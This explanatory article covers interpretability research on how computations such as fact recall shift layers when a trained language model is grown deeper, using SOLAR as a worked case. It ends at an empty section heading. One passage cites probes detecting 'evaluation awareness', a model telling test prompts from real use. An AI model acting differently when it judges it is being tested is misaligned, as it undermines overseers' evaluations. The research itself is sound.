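# Where computations end up when layers are added to a trained language model

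## Why adding layers to a trained model is a test of location

Large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own learned weights. The number of layers is the model's depth. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48. Engineers usually choose the depth before training starts, but they can increase it later by copying some of the trained model's layers or inserting new ones, then training the deeper model further.

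The *base model* is the original trained model, which has n layers. Adding layers to it produces the *grown model*, which has N layers. The *growth rule* is the recipe for which layers to copy or create and where to put them. *Continued training* is any training after the layers are added.

Researchers who study the internals of language models often find that a particular piece of processing, such as recalling a fact, happens mostly around a particular layer. The reason is much less clear. The location may depend on how many layers come before it, what fraction of the way through the model it is, or how many layers remain before the output. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations in a single model, because the same layer fits all three. After layers are added, the explanations predict different layers, so researchers can test them by checking where the processing happens.

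### What it means for a computation to sit at a layer

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then does two things. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for a later word can take in something from an earlier one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each token's vector separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer as two additions:

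h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and Norm is a rescaling step. Attention and the MLP each add to h without overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. (Some model families run attention and the MLP in parallel, which doesn't affect the argument.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, a channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

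This design makes growth possible because each layer outputs a stream of the same size as the one it takes in. An engineer can insert an extra layer and the model will still run, well or badly. The equations also don't include the layer's number, so a layer moved from position 16 to position 24 applies the same function as before to whatever stream now reaches it. A layer's number can matter only through what earlier layers have added to the stream and what later layers do afterwards.

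Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model completes the sentence with "Seattle". To find where the model recalls this fact, a researcher could remove one layer at a time and see which removal most lowers the probability of "Seattle". That layer is only roughly the location of the recall, because some layers are needed for every prediction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that removing the first layer severely damages a model's predictions in general, so the effect on one fact is informative only when compared with the effect on unrelated text.

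In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer produced the correct answer. They then restored one vector at a time to its value from the noise-free run to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

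So "the fact is at layer 15" is shorthand for a peak in a profile that spans a range of middle layers. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If they are right, no layer in that range is special, and we should expect locations to be only loosely fixed in a model with added layers too.

### Three places it could go

Suppose a base model has 32 layers and recalls a fact at layer 16, and an engineer grows it to 48 layers.

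The *absolute-index hypothesis* predicts that the recall still happens at layer 16. Under this hypothesis, the earlier layers take a certain number of steps to prepare what the computation needs, and adding layers further on doesn't change that number.

Under the *relative-depth hypothesis*, a computation stays at the same fraction of the model's total depth. A computation halfway through the base model would also be halfway through the grown model, at layer 24. One would expect this if training spreads computations over however many layers the model has.

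Under the *output-anchored hypothesis*, the recall stays 16 layers from the end, as it was before layers were added, which puts it at layer 32. That would make sense if the last layers carry out a fixed routine for turning an answer into a prediction, and everything else has to be ready when that routine starts.

Different hypotheses may hold for different computations. Assembling word pieces into words might well stay near the input, while the final sharpening of the prediction stays near the output.

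The answer has practical uses, because several methods for monitoring or changing models are applied at a specific layer. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from the residual stream at one layer. An edit changes the weights of a chosen layer, as when Meng and colleagues made a model place the Space Needle in Paris. A steering vector is a direction added to the stream at one layer to change the model's behaviour. Anyone who has tuned one of these at layer 16 of a 32-layer model has to choose a layer for it in the 48-layer version, and the three hypotheses imply three different layers. They could search all 48, but a reliable rule would save most of the time and compute that the search would take.

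Such a rule would be less useful for editing than it seems, because knowing where the recall of a fact had moved would not automatically show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where tracing found a fact with how well edits at each layer worked. Once the choice of layer was accounted for, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in edit success.

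### Why not simply compare a small model with a large one?

Developers release models in families of several sizes, so the easy way to test the hypotheses is to look for the same computation in a shallow model and a deep one from the same family. Much of what researchers have found through comparisons like this favours relative depth. Csordás and colleagues took two separately trained models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller to every layer of the larger. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth.

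Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared layers by which texts in a sample of 2,048 produced the most similar internal vectors in each. Across 24 models from several companies, the layers that matched best were at proportional depths. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the point where layers switch from mostly erasing what is in the residual stream to reinforcing it stays at a stable share of the depth as models get bigger.

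However, Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked specifically for whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. The best layer for a probe was 96% of the way through the stack in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 2% of the way through in the 14-billion-parameter one. Csordás and colleagues found that the layers of models of these same two sizes line up closely.

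Both results can be true. A map between whole residual streams mostly reflects their largest signals, so one faint signal can move without disturbing the overall match. Manek's signal was fairly faint, with peak scores of 0.79 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and two Llama 3.2 models showed no shift. A probe also finds where information is easy to read, which may not be where the model uses it. Still, a general resemblance between layers doesn't show where any one computation happens.

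A more basic problem is that a larger model isn't always deeper. In the Pythia family, the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, according to a table in Lad and colleagues. In the SmolLM2 family, the larger model is shallower. *When More Becomes Less*, a 2026 paper on repetition effects, lists 32 layers with vectors of length 960 for the 360-million-parameter model, and 24 layers with vectors of length 2,048 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Separately trained models can also differ in their data, random starting weights and length of training, so when a computation turns up at a different layer, depth is only one of several possible causes.

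There is also no natural way to match up the parts of two networks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2020 study of how networks lose old skills, notes that neurons in one network have no built-in counterparts in another.

A grown model rules out most of these explanations. It has the same width and tokenizer as its base model, and we know where its weights came from. Each base layer has a known *inherited position*, which is the place, or places, where its weights sit just after growth. The 700th number in the residual stream, for example, starts out with the same role in both models. If the recall of a fact later happens away from its inherited position, continued training caused the change.

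Adding layers to a trained model is an imperfect test of location. The growth rule sets each layer's position before further training, and that alone can look like support for a hypothesis. For example, a rule that adds every new layer on top leaves old layer 16 at layer 16, which is not evidence that computations keep their layer number. The test is also narrower than a comparison of separately trained models. It shows whether further training moves a computation from its existing place, which may differ from where the computation would end up in a 48-layer model trained from scratch.

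### A natural experiment

In a natural experiment, the factor a researcher cares about has changed for reasons unrelated to the research. Epidemiologists use natural experiments when they can't assign people to treatments. Language models grown by adding layers are natural experiments on where computations end up, because the people who built them had other aims. SOLAR's builders joined two overlapping copies of one model, and LLaMA Pro's builders put new layers between frozen old ones. They wanted cheaper training or better scores. *All is Not Lost*, a 2025 paper on repairing interrupted training runs, states that starting new layers from a neighbouring layer's weights makes training more efficient and improves reasoning.

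People who add layers to trained language models have mostly measured loss and benchmark results. No known study has tracked a specific fact or circuit (a set of components that together carry out one computation) through the addition of layers. The evidence on where computations end up is therefore mostly indirect and comes from a few standard tools.

### The tools

The *logit lens* skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final step directly to the residual stream at a middle layer. This gives a list of likely next tokens at that depth, which shows the layer at which "Seattle" first ranks top. The method fails on some models, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for two of them, the top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token.

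Their *tuned lens* first applies a small correction to the stream. Each layer has its own correction, trained to match the model's final output. This gives better predictions but measures something slightly different. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the plain logit lens because they wanted to know how close the stream already was to a readable answer, not what it would become after more processing.

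*Skipping* a layer means passing the residual stream through unchanged and comparing the model's output with a normal run's. *Swapping* means running two neighbouring layers in reverse order. If a swap does little harm, the order of those two layers can't matter much, which is useful to know before arguing about whether a computation belongs at layer 16 or 17. Both methods show what the model loses, but not what the layers were computing.

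*Activation patching* is more specific. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some internal values during a run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observing the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the saved values come from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and are patched into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If patching the values at one layer and token makes the model answer "Paris", those values were enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Repeating this at every layer gives a profile across layers. The noise-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues is a variant of activation patching.

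The remaining tools compare layers without interfering with them. *Cosine similarity of weights* treats the weights of two layers as two long lists of numbers, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' Euclidean norms. Identical layers score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The score is of little use for comparing separately trained models, because their neurons don't correspond. It is much more useful in a grown model, where two copies of a layer start at exactly 1 and any drop comes from continued training. However, it measures only how far the weights have moved, and a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

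*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the outputs of two layers. One runs the same texts through both layers and records, for each layer, how similar every text's vector is to every other's. CKA measures how well the two tables of similarities agree, on a scale from 0 to 1 (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025). Rotating or uniformly rescaling the vectors doesn't change the score, and the layers can have different widths, so CKA can compare layers from unrelated models. A high score means that the two layers arrange the texts in the same way, though they may have done quite different things to get there. Neighbouring layers often score high simply because each layer only adds to the stream, so most of what they pass on is the same.

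## What each hypothesis predicts, and how to tell them apart

Let i be the layer of the base model where a computation sits, counting from 1 at the input. The three hypotheses give three positions in the grown model:

- absolute index: i
- relative depth: iN/n
- output-anchored: i + (N − n)

Suppose a 12-layer model grows to 18 layers, and some behaviour sits at layer 4 of the base model. The absolute-index hypothesis predicts layer 4 again. The relative-depth hypothesis predicts layer 6, because 4 × 18/12 = 6. The output-anchored hypothesis predicts layer 10, which has eight layers after it, as layer 4 did in the base model.

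The predictions are further apart for some layers than for others:

| Layer in the 12-layer base model | Absolute index | Relative depth | Output-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| 11 | 11 | 16.5 | 17 |

The absolute-index and relative-depth hypotheses predict nearly the same layer for computations close to the input, as do the relative-depth and output-anchored hypotheses for computations close to the output. For a computation at layer i of an n-layer base model expanded to N layers, the first two predictions differ by i(N − n)/n layers and the last two by (N − n)(1 − i/n). The first gap grows with i while the second shrinks. They are equal at the middle of the base model, where each is half the number of added layers, so computations there are best for telling the three hypotheses apart.

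Even there, the gap in this example is only three layers, which is small given that Meng and colleagues traced fact recall to a range of middle layers. Adding more layers helps because it widens the gaps proportionally. They were eight layers wide in the earlier example of 32 layers growing to 48.

### The computation may just stay with its weights

The formulas leave out a simpler possibility: the computation may stay with its weights at the inherited position.

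Adding new layers on top makes that position match the absolute-index prediction, and other growth rules make it match the other hypotheses' predictions. In the growth from 12 layers to 18, if the six new layers go underneath, the weights of layer 4 land at layer 10, which matches the output-anchored prediction. If one new layer goes after every two old ones, old layer 4 lands at 5, old layer 8 at 11 and old layer 12 at 17, always within one layer of the relative-depth prediction. If all six go in the middle, layers 1 to 6 keep their index, while layers 7 to 12 keep their distance to the output.

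Staying put is therefore the null result in all of these models, the one to expect if continued training moves nothing.

There is also some reason to think that computations often stay in their original layers. Training changes weights in small steps from their current values, and if a layer already does something useful, there is little reason to rebuild it elsewhere. Csordás and colleagues trained a finished model, Llama 3.2 3B, on arithmetic problems for a further 10,000 steps. The model then appeared to use more of its depth on a summary measure, but on individual problems the change was marginal and affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Smaller models that they trained from scratch on the same kind of problem did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. They concluded that further training may not be enough to change a pretrained model's behaviour fundamentally.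 This is only weak evidence about grown models, which may train for much longer than 10,000 steps and have new layers to fill.

The informative outcome is a computation moving from its inherited position. If the six new layers were added on top and the computation moved from layer 4 to layer 6, the relative-depth hypothesis would predict the move, but neither the growth rule nor the absolute-index hypothesis could explain it. A growth rule is a fair test of a hypothesis only when it puts the old weights somewhere other than where the hypothesis predicts the computation will end up.

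### One number for the shift

Comparing whole profiles between models of different depth is awkward, so it helps to have a summary. The one below is arithmetic made for this reference, not an established measure. Let e_i be the size of the effect at layer i, for instance how much the probability of the right answer falls when a researcher skips that layer. The effect-weighted mean layer is

c = Σ i·e_i / Σ e_i

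(Csordás and colleagues call this kind of average a depth score, and *From Growing to Looping* (2026) follows them.) If c is the mean in the base model and c′ the mean in the grown model, then

shift = (c′ − c) / (N − n)

The shift is the number of layers the computation moved divided by the number of layers added. Under the absolute-index hypothesis, c′ = c, so the shift is 0. Under the output-anchored hypothesis, c′ = c + (N − n), so the shift is 1. Under the relative-depth hypothesis, c′ = cN/n, so c′ − c = c(N − n)/n and the shift is c/n, the fraction of the base model's depth at which the computation started.

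For the behaviour at layer 4 of 12, the three values are 0, 0.33 and 1. Suppose the effects are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at layers 3, 4 and 5 of the base model, so c = 4, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at layers 5, 6 and 7 of the grown model, so c′ = 6. The shift is then 2/6, or 0.33, as relative depth predicts. The value for the null result depends on the growth rule. It would be 0 if all the new layers were added on top and 1 if they were all added underneath.

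The width of the profile also helps tell the hypotheses apart, and the mean doesn't capture it. If each layer i moves to iN/n, a computation spread over several layers also widens, by a factor of 1.5 when 12 layers become 18. Under the other two hypotheses, the profile moves but keeps its width.

The effect-weighted mean layer is misleading when the effect has two peaks, because it can fall between them, on a layer that has no effect. Growth rules that copy layers make this likely, since both copies may keep performing the same computation. Negative effects can also put the mean outside the model. For example, an effect of 3 at layer 4 and −2 at layer 10 gives a mean of −8. The shift in the mean is worth computing only after looking at the effect at every layer.

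### The controls

A measured shift could have several causes besides the added depth, and separating them takes five comparisons.

The test that needs the least compute is to measure the grown model before any further training. This shows where the growth rule alone puts the computation, which may not be exactly the inherited position. A moved layer can receive input very different from what it was trained on, especially just after a seam, where two layers that were not neighbours in the base model meet. Its weights may then do their original job badly or not at all. Any change after this measurement comes from continued training.

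Continued training could move a computation even without added layers. Ruling this out requires training the base model on the same extra data for as long as the grown model. Wolfram and Schein's comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, which have the same number of layers, shows how much training alone can change. On ordinary web text, the two versions matched closely at every depth, but on prompts that contained instructions, their later layers were much less alike. Someone who had added layers and tuned the model at the same time could easily have attributed that difference to the extra layers.

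A third model, trained from scratch at the final depth, shows where the computation settles without growth. Suppose the computation moves from layer 4 to layer 7 as the grown model trains, and is also at layer 7 in the from-scratch model. Then the model's depth probably determines the location, and training has undone the growth rule's initial placement. If the computation settles at different layers in the two models, the grown model's history still affects its location.

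Growing a second model to the same depth by a different rule also helps distinguish the hypotheses. One rule might leave the weights of layer 4 in place while another moves them to layer 10. If the behaviour appears at layer 4 in the first model and layer 10 in the second, it followed its weights. If it appears at layer 6 in both, that is strong evidence for the relative-depth hypothesis, because neither rule moved those weights to layer 6. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compares two growth rules with each other and with a conventionally trained model.

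Finally, repeating the experiment with several random seeds shows how much a computation's location varies by chance. A shift of one layer is weak evidence if two runs that differ only in their seed place the computation two layers apart.

### What separately trained models show

The linear maps that Csordás and colleagues fitted between two Qwen 2.5 models provide a rough benchmark for the from-scratch control. They fitted the maps to find out whether a deeper model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation. If it did, they reasoned, parts of its residual stream should be hard to predict from the shallower model's.

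They scored each map by the size of its error relative to that of the large model's true vector. The two models had to share a tokenizer, so that their tokens lined up, and come from independent training runs. The work took 80 GPU-days.

The results form a grid, with the small model's layers along one side and the large model's along the other. If layers corresponded by absolute index, the best matches would start at the input corner and stop partway up the large model, so its top layers would have no counterpart. If they corresponded by distance from the output, the matches would end at the output corner, and the large model's first layers would have no counterpart. If they corresponded by relative depth, the matches would form a line from corner to corner, which is where Csordás and colleagues found the smallest errors. They describe the large model as a stretched-out version of the small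 one, with the large model doing the same work in smaller steps. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, and they note that the result comes from a single pair of models.

In a broader comparison published in October 2026, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps in both directions between every pair of seven models from three families, 42 maps in all. Their method rebuilds each layer of a target model as a weighted mixture of a source model's layers, and the weights show which layers correspond. Much of the weight lay near the relative-depth line, but the pattern was often curved, with a bulge around the middle when the two models had different depths. Each target layer also drew on a band of source layers, and restricting it to one source layer lowered every retrieval score.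 Maps that could change with the prompt did better than fixed ones, so two models may not have a single layer correspondence that holds for every input.

Sudakov and colleagues also compared relative depth directly with a rule that counts layers back from the output. They replaced the learned layer weights with one fixed rule or the other and kept the rest of their method the same. The scores measure how often a prompt's rebuilt vector can be matched to its true vector, and vice versa, among those of other prompts. From larger models to smaller ones, the two rules nearly tied on one score (0.757 for relative depth and 0.759 for counting back), and relative depth led on another (0.918 to 0.874). Counting back works only when the source model is at least as deep as the target, so its averages may cover fewer pairs. Relative depth did slightly better overall, but counting back did nearly as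 well, even though it should be quite wrong if relative depth is right.

Part of the reason is probably that the streams at different layers share most of their content. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured this overlap with a score that equals the number of layers, L, if the streams have nothing in common, and 1 if they are all alike. They proved that even in an idealised model where every layer adds something unrelated to the rest, the score is only 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 at any depth. In real models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, they measured scores between 1.15 and 2.30.

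Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't mean the layers do nothing. When the score is low, though, matching whole streams is an imprecise way to locate anything. If the streams at layers 20 and 24 are nearly the same, a linear map from either will work about equally well, even if a particular fact enters the stream at layer 22.

Relative depth also seems to fit some parts of a model better than others. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, as absolute index predicts, but the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller one. They suggest that every model needs about the same number of steps to parse its input, while the more abstract work in the middle can take up as many layers as are available. Their statistical test for a diagonal pattern was positive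 for every pair of models, but it can't separate the three hypotheses because it only checks whether similarity is higher inside a wide diagonal band than outside it. For models of 12 and 18 layers, that band would pair layer 4 with every layer from 4 to 10, a range that includes all three predictions.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares five models at matched relative depths, using the distances between their internal vectors for the same passages of prose. The average rank correlation was about 0.65 at the last layer and 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle, so agreement is weakest roughly where the hypotheses differ most. Wolfram and Schein, who looked for the best match at any depth, found middle layers about as similar across models as early and late ones. Perhaps the true counterparts of middle layers are at different relative depths, and a fixed pairing misses them, though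 the two studies also used different models and measures.

These comparisons are all of streams. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared causal effects instead, which comes closer to locating a computation. They used activation patching on five models, with 28 to 48 layers, that answer questions about images, to find the components involved when a model reports an object that isn't in the picture. By relative depth, the pattern was broadly similar in all five models. Components that drove the errors clustered in early layers and at the two ends of the network, and components that supported correct answers clustered from the middle onwards. Layer by layer, the profiles barely correlated, with no coefficient above 0.33 in absolute value, and two sizes of the same model were no more alike than unrelated models. The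 broad similarity is also inferred from tests that failed to find a difference, which is weaker than positive evidence that the patterns are the same.

Relative depth is a reasonable first guess for the broad region where a computation sits in a deeper model trained from scratch. It is too coarse to predict that a computation at layer 4 of 12 will be at layer 6 of 18 rather than layer 5 or 7. If a computation in a grown model is two layers away from where relative depth predicts, that doesn't clearly refute the prediction.

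### Computations that belong to several layers at once

All three formulas assume that each computation happens in a single layer. But many computations may be carried out by several layers together, in which case no single layer is the right location.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, set out to isolate what layers produce only together. In the simplest case there are two layers, i and then j. Let h be the stream that enters layer i, and let g_i(h) and g_j(h) be what each layer would add to it. When both layers run, layer j receives h + g_i(h). The joint part is the difference that this makes to layer j:

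g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

If it is zero, layer j adds the same thing whether or not layer i has run, and the two layers are independent even though one comes after the other.

For longer runs of layers they used inclusion–exclusion, the counting rule that corrects for overlaps by alternately subtracting and adding. With three layers, they took the output of all three, subtracted the output of each pair, added back the output of each single layer, and subtracted the untouched input. What remains is the part that needs all three. In general, for a set T of layers,

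U_T(h) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F^S(h)

The sum runs over every subset S of T, including the empty one, and F^S(h) is the stream after only the layers in S have run, in their usual order. A window of six layers therefore takes 64 runs. The size of U_T was divided by the size of what the last layer in the window normally adds. This ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a share of that layer's output.

They applied this to every window of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, which have public checkpoints from different stages of training. The joint part grew during training in every model and at every window size. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 0.35 to 0.58 for pairs of layers and from 0.02 to 1.23 for windows of six. The rise began only after about 2 billion tokens of training, so stacking layers isn't enough to cause it.

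Kim and Lim then deleted the joint part from the stream just after the last layer of the window and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. As a control, they deleted a random direction of the same size at the same place. Deleting the joint part raised perplexity more in all 35 combinations of model and window size. For windows of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random direction. The differences were much smaller in Amber-7B, where the two factors for windows of four layers were 1.1 and 1.04.

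The objection is partly right. If layers 5 to 7 produce something only together, skipping any one of them destroys it, so the tallest bar in a layer-by-layer profile doesn't identify its location. But the part that depends on layers working together isn't spread evenly over the model. In Pythia-410M, it became concentrated in a band of fairly early layers during training. A researcher would therefore have to follow a run of layers through a growth step, and the three hypotheses still apply to that run. Absolute index and output anchoring predict that it would stay together, while relative depth predicts that it would spread out.

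Growth rules can also split such a run. If layers 5 to 8 of a 12-layer model work jointly and an engineer inserts six layers after layer 6, layers 5 and 6 stay in place while layers 7 and 8 become layers 13 and 14. The joint computation stays intact if the new layers at first leave the stream unchanged. Otherwise it could break, and continued training would then have to repair it or rebuild it elsewhere. In either case, the mean position falls among the new layers, where none of the original work happens.

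Kim and Lim measured only neighbouring layers, and skipping layers creates streams that don't occur in normal use. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's output from the input of each later layer in Llama 3.1 70B, and found that the layers that build directly on it were not always close to it. Adding layers to a model can move such a pair further apart without changing either layer's weights.

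## SOLAR: two overlapping copies of one model

SOLAR 10.7B is a 48-layer language model from Upstage, a South Korean company. Upstage joined two trimmed copies of Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers, end to end. It then continued pretraining, training the combined model further on the original task of predicting the next token. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) call this two-step method depth up-scaling in *SOLAR 10.7B*.

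### The surgery

SOLAR is built from two copies of a base model with n layers. The first copy loses its last m layers, the second loses its first m layers, and the output of the first feeds into the second. The grown model has N = 2(n − m) layers.

For SOLAR, n is 32 and m is 8. The first copy supplies layers 1 to 24 and the second supplies layers 9 to 32, for a total of 48 layers. The builders chose 48 because their hardware suited a model of between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and that choice determined m.

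Just after the two copies are joined, positions 1 to 24 do exactly what they did in Mistral 7B. The residual stream leaving position 24 went into layer 25 in the original model, but now goes into a second copy of layer 9, which had previously received only the output of layer 8. After this junction, called the seam, every layer again follows the same layer as in Mistral 7B.

Equivalently, the model is Mistral 7B with a second copy of layers 9 to 24 inserted between layers 24 and 25.

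### Why the builders cut the middle out

Kim and colleagues removed layers to reduce the mismatch where the two copies meet. They define the layer distance between two neighbours in the grown model as the difference between their layer numbers in the base model. In an ordinary model this distance is always 1. Running all 32 layers twice would be the simplest way to add depth, but layer 32 would then feed layer 1, a distance of 31. They thought continued training might not repair that mismatch quickly. Dropping eight layers on each side of the junction reduces the distance to 15, and they credit the method's success to this reduction.

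That explanation is plausible, but the SOLAR paper doesn't test it. Its ablation studies, which remove or vary one ingredient at a time, cover the later instruction and alignment tuning but not the cut.

Full doubling also differs from SOLAR in two ways at once, the layer distance at the seam and the number of added layers. The seam joins layer n − m to layer m + 1, a distance of n − 2m − 1. The number of added layers is N − n = n − 2m, so the distance is always one less than the number of added layers. Full doubling has a distance of 31 where SOLAR has 15, but it also adds 32 layers where SOLAR adds 16. Any 48-layer model built from two overlapping copies of a 32-layer model has a distance of 15 at the seam.

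### The drop and the recovery

Performance fell after the surgery and then recovered rapidly during continued pretraining, according to Kim and colleagues, who put no numbers on either in their account of the method. Other researchers have measured the drop because they use SOLAR's growth rule as a baseline for their own. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LESA*, applied it to six models, adding half as many layers again to each, and measured perplexity before any further training:

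| Base model | Perplexity of the base model | Perplexity just after growth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.20 | 7.81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.98 | 4.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 9.30 | 11.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.03 | 7.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.78 | infinite |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4.43 | 6.51 |

For Llama 3 8B, the rise in perplexity means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct next token fell from about 19% to about 13%. This loss is real but mild for a model whose intermediate output has gone back through 16 layers. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model broke down completely, but two smaller models from the same family did not.

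The evidence on recovery is less favourable to SOLAR's rule. Yang and colleagues used the rule to add layers to Llama 3 8B and trained the larger model on recent Wikipedia text for 6,000 steps. It then averaged 47.86 on benchmarks, against 64.30 for a model of the same depth grown by their own method.

*Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2025) compared a SOLAR-style version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 16 extra layers, with the original 32-layer model after training both on the same 1.5 billion tokens of educational web text. The extra layers still lowered performance after this training. The larger model averaged 64.24 on seven benchmarks, while the original averaged 66.25. The gap was wider on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the larger model scored 54.32 and the original 58.86.

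Both groups were promoting rival methods, and both trained briefly. Their results don't contradict the rapid recovery at Upstage, because nobody outside the company can tell how long that recovery took. Kim and colleagues list the datasets for instruction and alignment tuning, with sample counts, but for continued pretraining they give neither the number of tokens nor the source of the text. This is a serious gap for the question of where computations end up, because if the two copies of a layer still resembled each other in the finished model, it would be unremarkable after a billion tokens but quite surprising after a trillion.

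The finished SOLAR averaged 66.04 on six benchmarks, against 60.97 for its base model, Mistral 7B. More than half of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the score rose from 37.83 to 55.50. The other five scores rose by between 1.3 and 5.3 points. Without a Mistral 7B trained on the same undisclosed data, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the added depth and how much from the extra training text.

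### Where the old layers sit

In the first copy, layer i stays at position i. In the second copy, layer i comes after the n − m layers of the first copy and after the i − m − 1 layers that precede it in its own copy. Its position is therefore

(n − m) + (i − m) = i + (n − 2m) = i + (N − n)

This is exactly the output-anchored prediction for any n and m. The method always puts one set of copies where the absolute-index hypothesis predicts and the other set where the output-anchored hypothesis predicts. For example, *XMainframe* (Dau, Dao and colleagues, 2024) used the same recipe on a 30-layer model for computer code with m = 6, so its second copies sit at i + 18.

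In SOLAR, base layers 1 to 8 sit only at i, layers 25 to 32 only at i + 16, and layers 9 to 24 at both:

| Base layer | Inherited position in SOLAR | Absolute index | Relative depth | Output-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 and 28 | 12 | 18 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 and 32 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 20 | 20 and 36 | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| 28 | 44 | 28 | 42 | 44 |
| 32 | 48 | 32 | 48 | 48 |

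Only layer 32 has a copy at its relative-depth position, which is 1.5i for layer i. Layers 1, 2, 30 and 31 have copies within one layer of theirs, and the copies of all other layers are further away.

This makes SOLAR a fairer test of relative depth than of the other two hypotheses. Layer 24 in SOLAR is at the same relative depth as layer 16 in the original model. It starts with the weights of the original layer 24 and lies right before the seam. For fact recall to move there from layer 16, continued training would have to overwrite those weights or adapt them to recall facts in addition to what they already do.

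For layers 9 to 24, SOLAR also allows a comparison of the other two hypotheses, though one that favors the first copy. Positions 16 and 32, for example, start with identical weights, and training determines which of them keeps doing the original layer's job. Just after growth, a fact that Mistral 7B recalls at layer 16 is still recalled at position 16, because nothing earlier in the model has changed. Position 32 then applies the same weights to a stream that already contains the fact and has passed through the seam. If the later copy nevertheless did the job after training, that would be good evidence for output anchoring. It would be much less surprising if the earlier copy kept it.

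### Two peaks that average to the wrong answer

Duplicated layers are also where the effect-weighted mean layer, the summary from the previous section, goes wrong. Suppose that skipping layer 16 of Mistral 7B lowers the probability of "Seattle" by 0.6 and that no other layer matters, so c = 16. In SOLAR, suppose the two copies share the work equally, and skipping either one lowers the probability by 0.3. Then

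c′ = (16 × 0.3 + 32 × 0.3) / 0.6 = 24

shift = (24 − 16) / 16 = 0.5

The relative-depth hypothesis predicts a mean of 24 and a shift of 16/32, or 0.5. Both numbers match exactly, even though nothing has moved to the middle of the model and skipping layer 24 would have no effect.

The whole profile shows the two peaks immediately. Repeating the measurement for computations from other layers also reveals them. When both copies contribute equally, the mean is i + 8 for every duplicated layer, so the shift is always 0.5. Under relative depth the shift is i/32, which rises from 0.28 at layer 9 to 0.75 at layer 24 and equals 0.5 only at layer 16. An average is therefore least reliable in SOLAR for computations from the middle of the base model, although the middle is generally the best place to tell the hypotheses apart.

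The values are also misleading when the two copies split the computation unequally. If the first copy does three quarters of it, the mean is 20 and the shift is 0.25, which fits none of the hypotheses.

Even the full profile can fail if researchers skip only one layer at a time. When either copy can supply the fact on its own, skipping one barely changes the answer, so the profile looks flat at both positions. Researchers can test for this by also skipping both copies together. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, each copy backs up the other.

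### Mi:dm 2.0: copying the layers that change least

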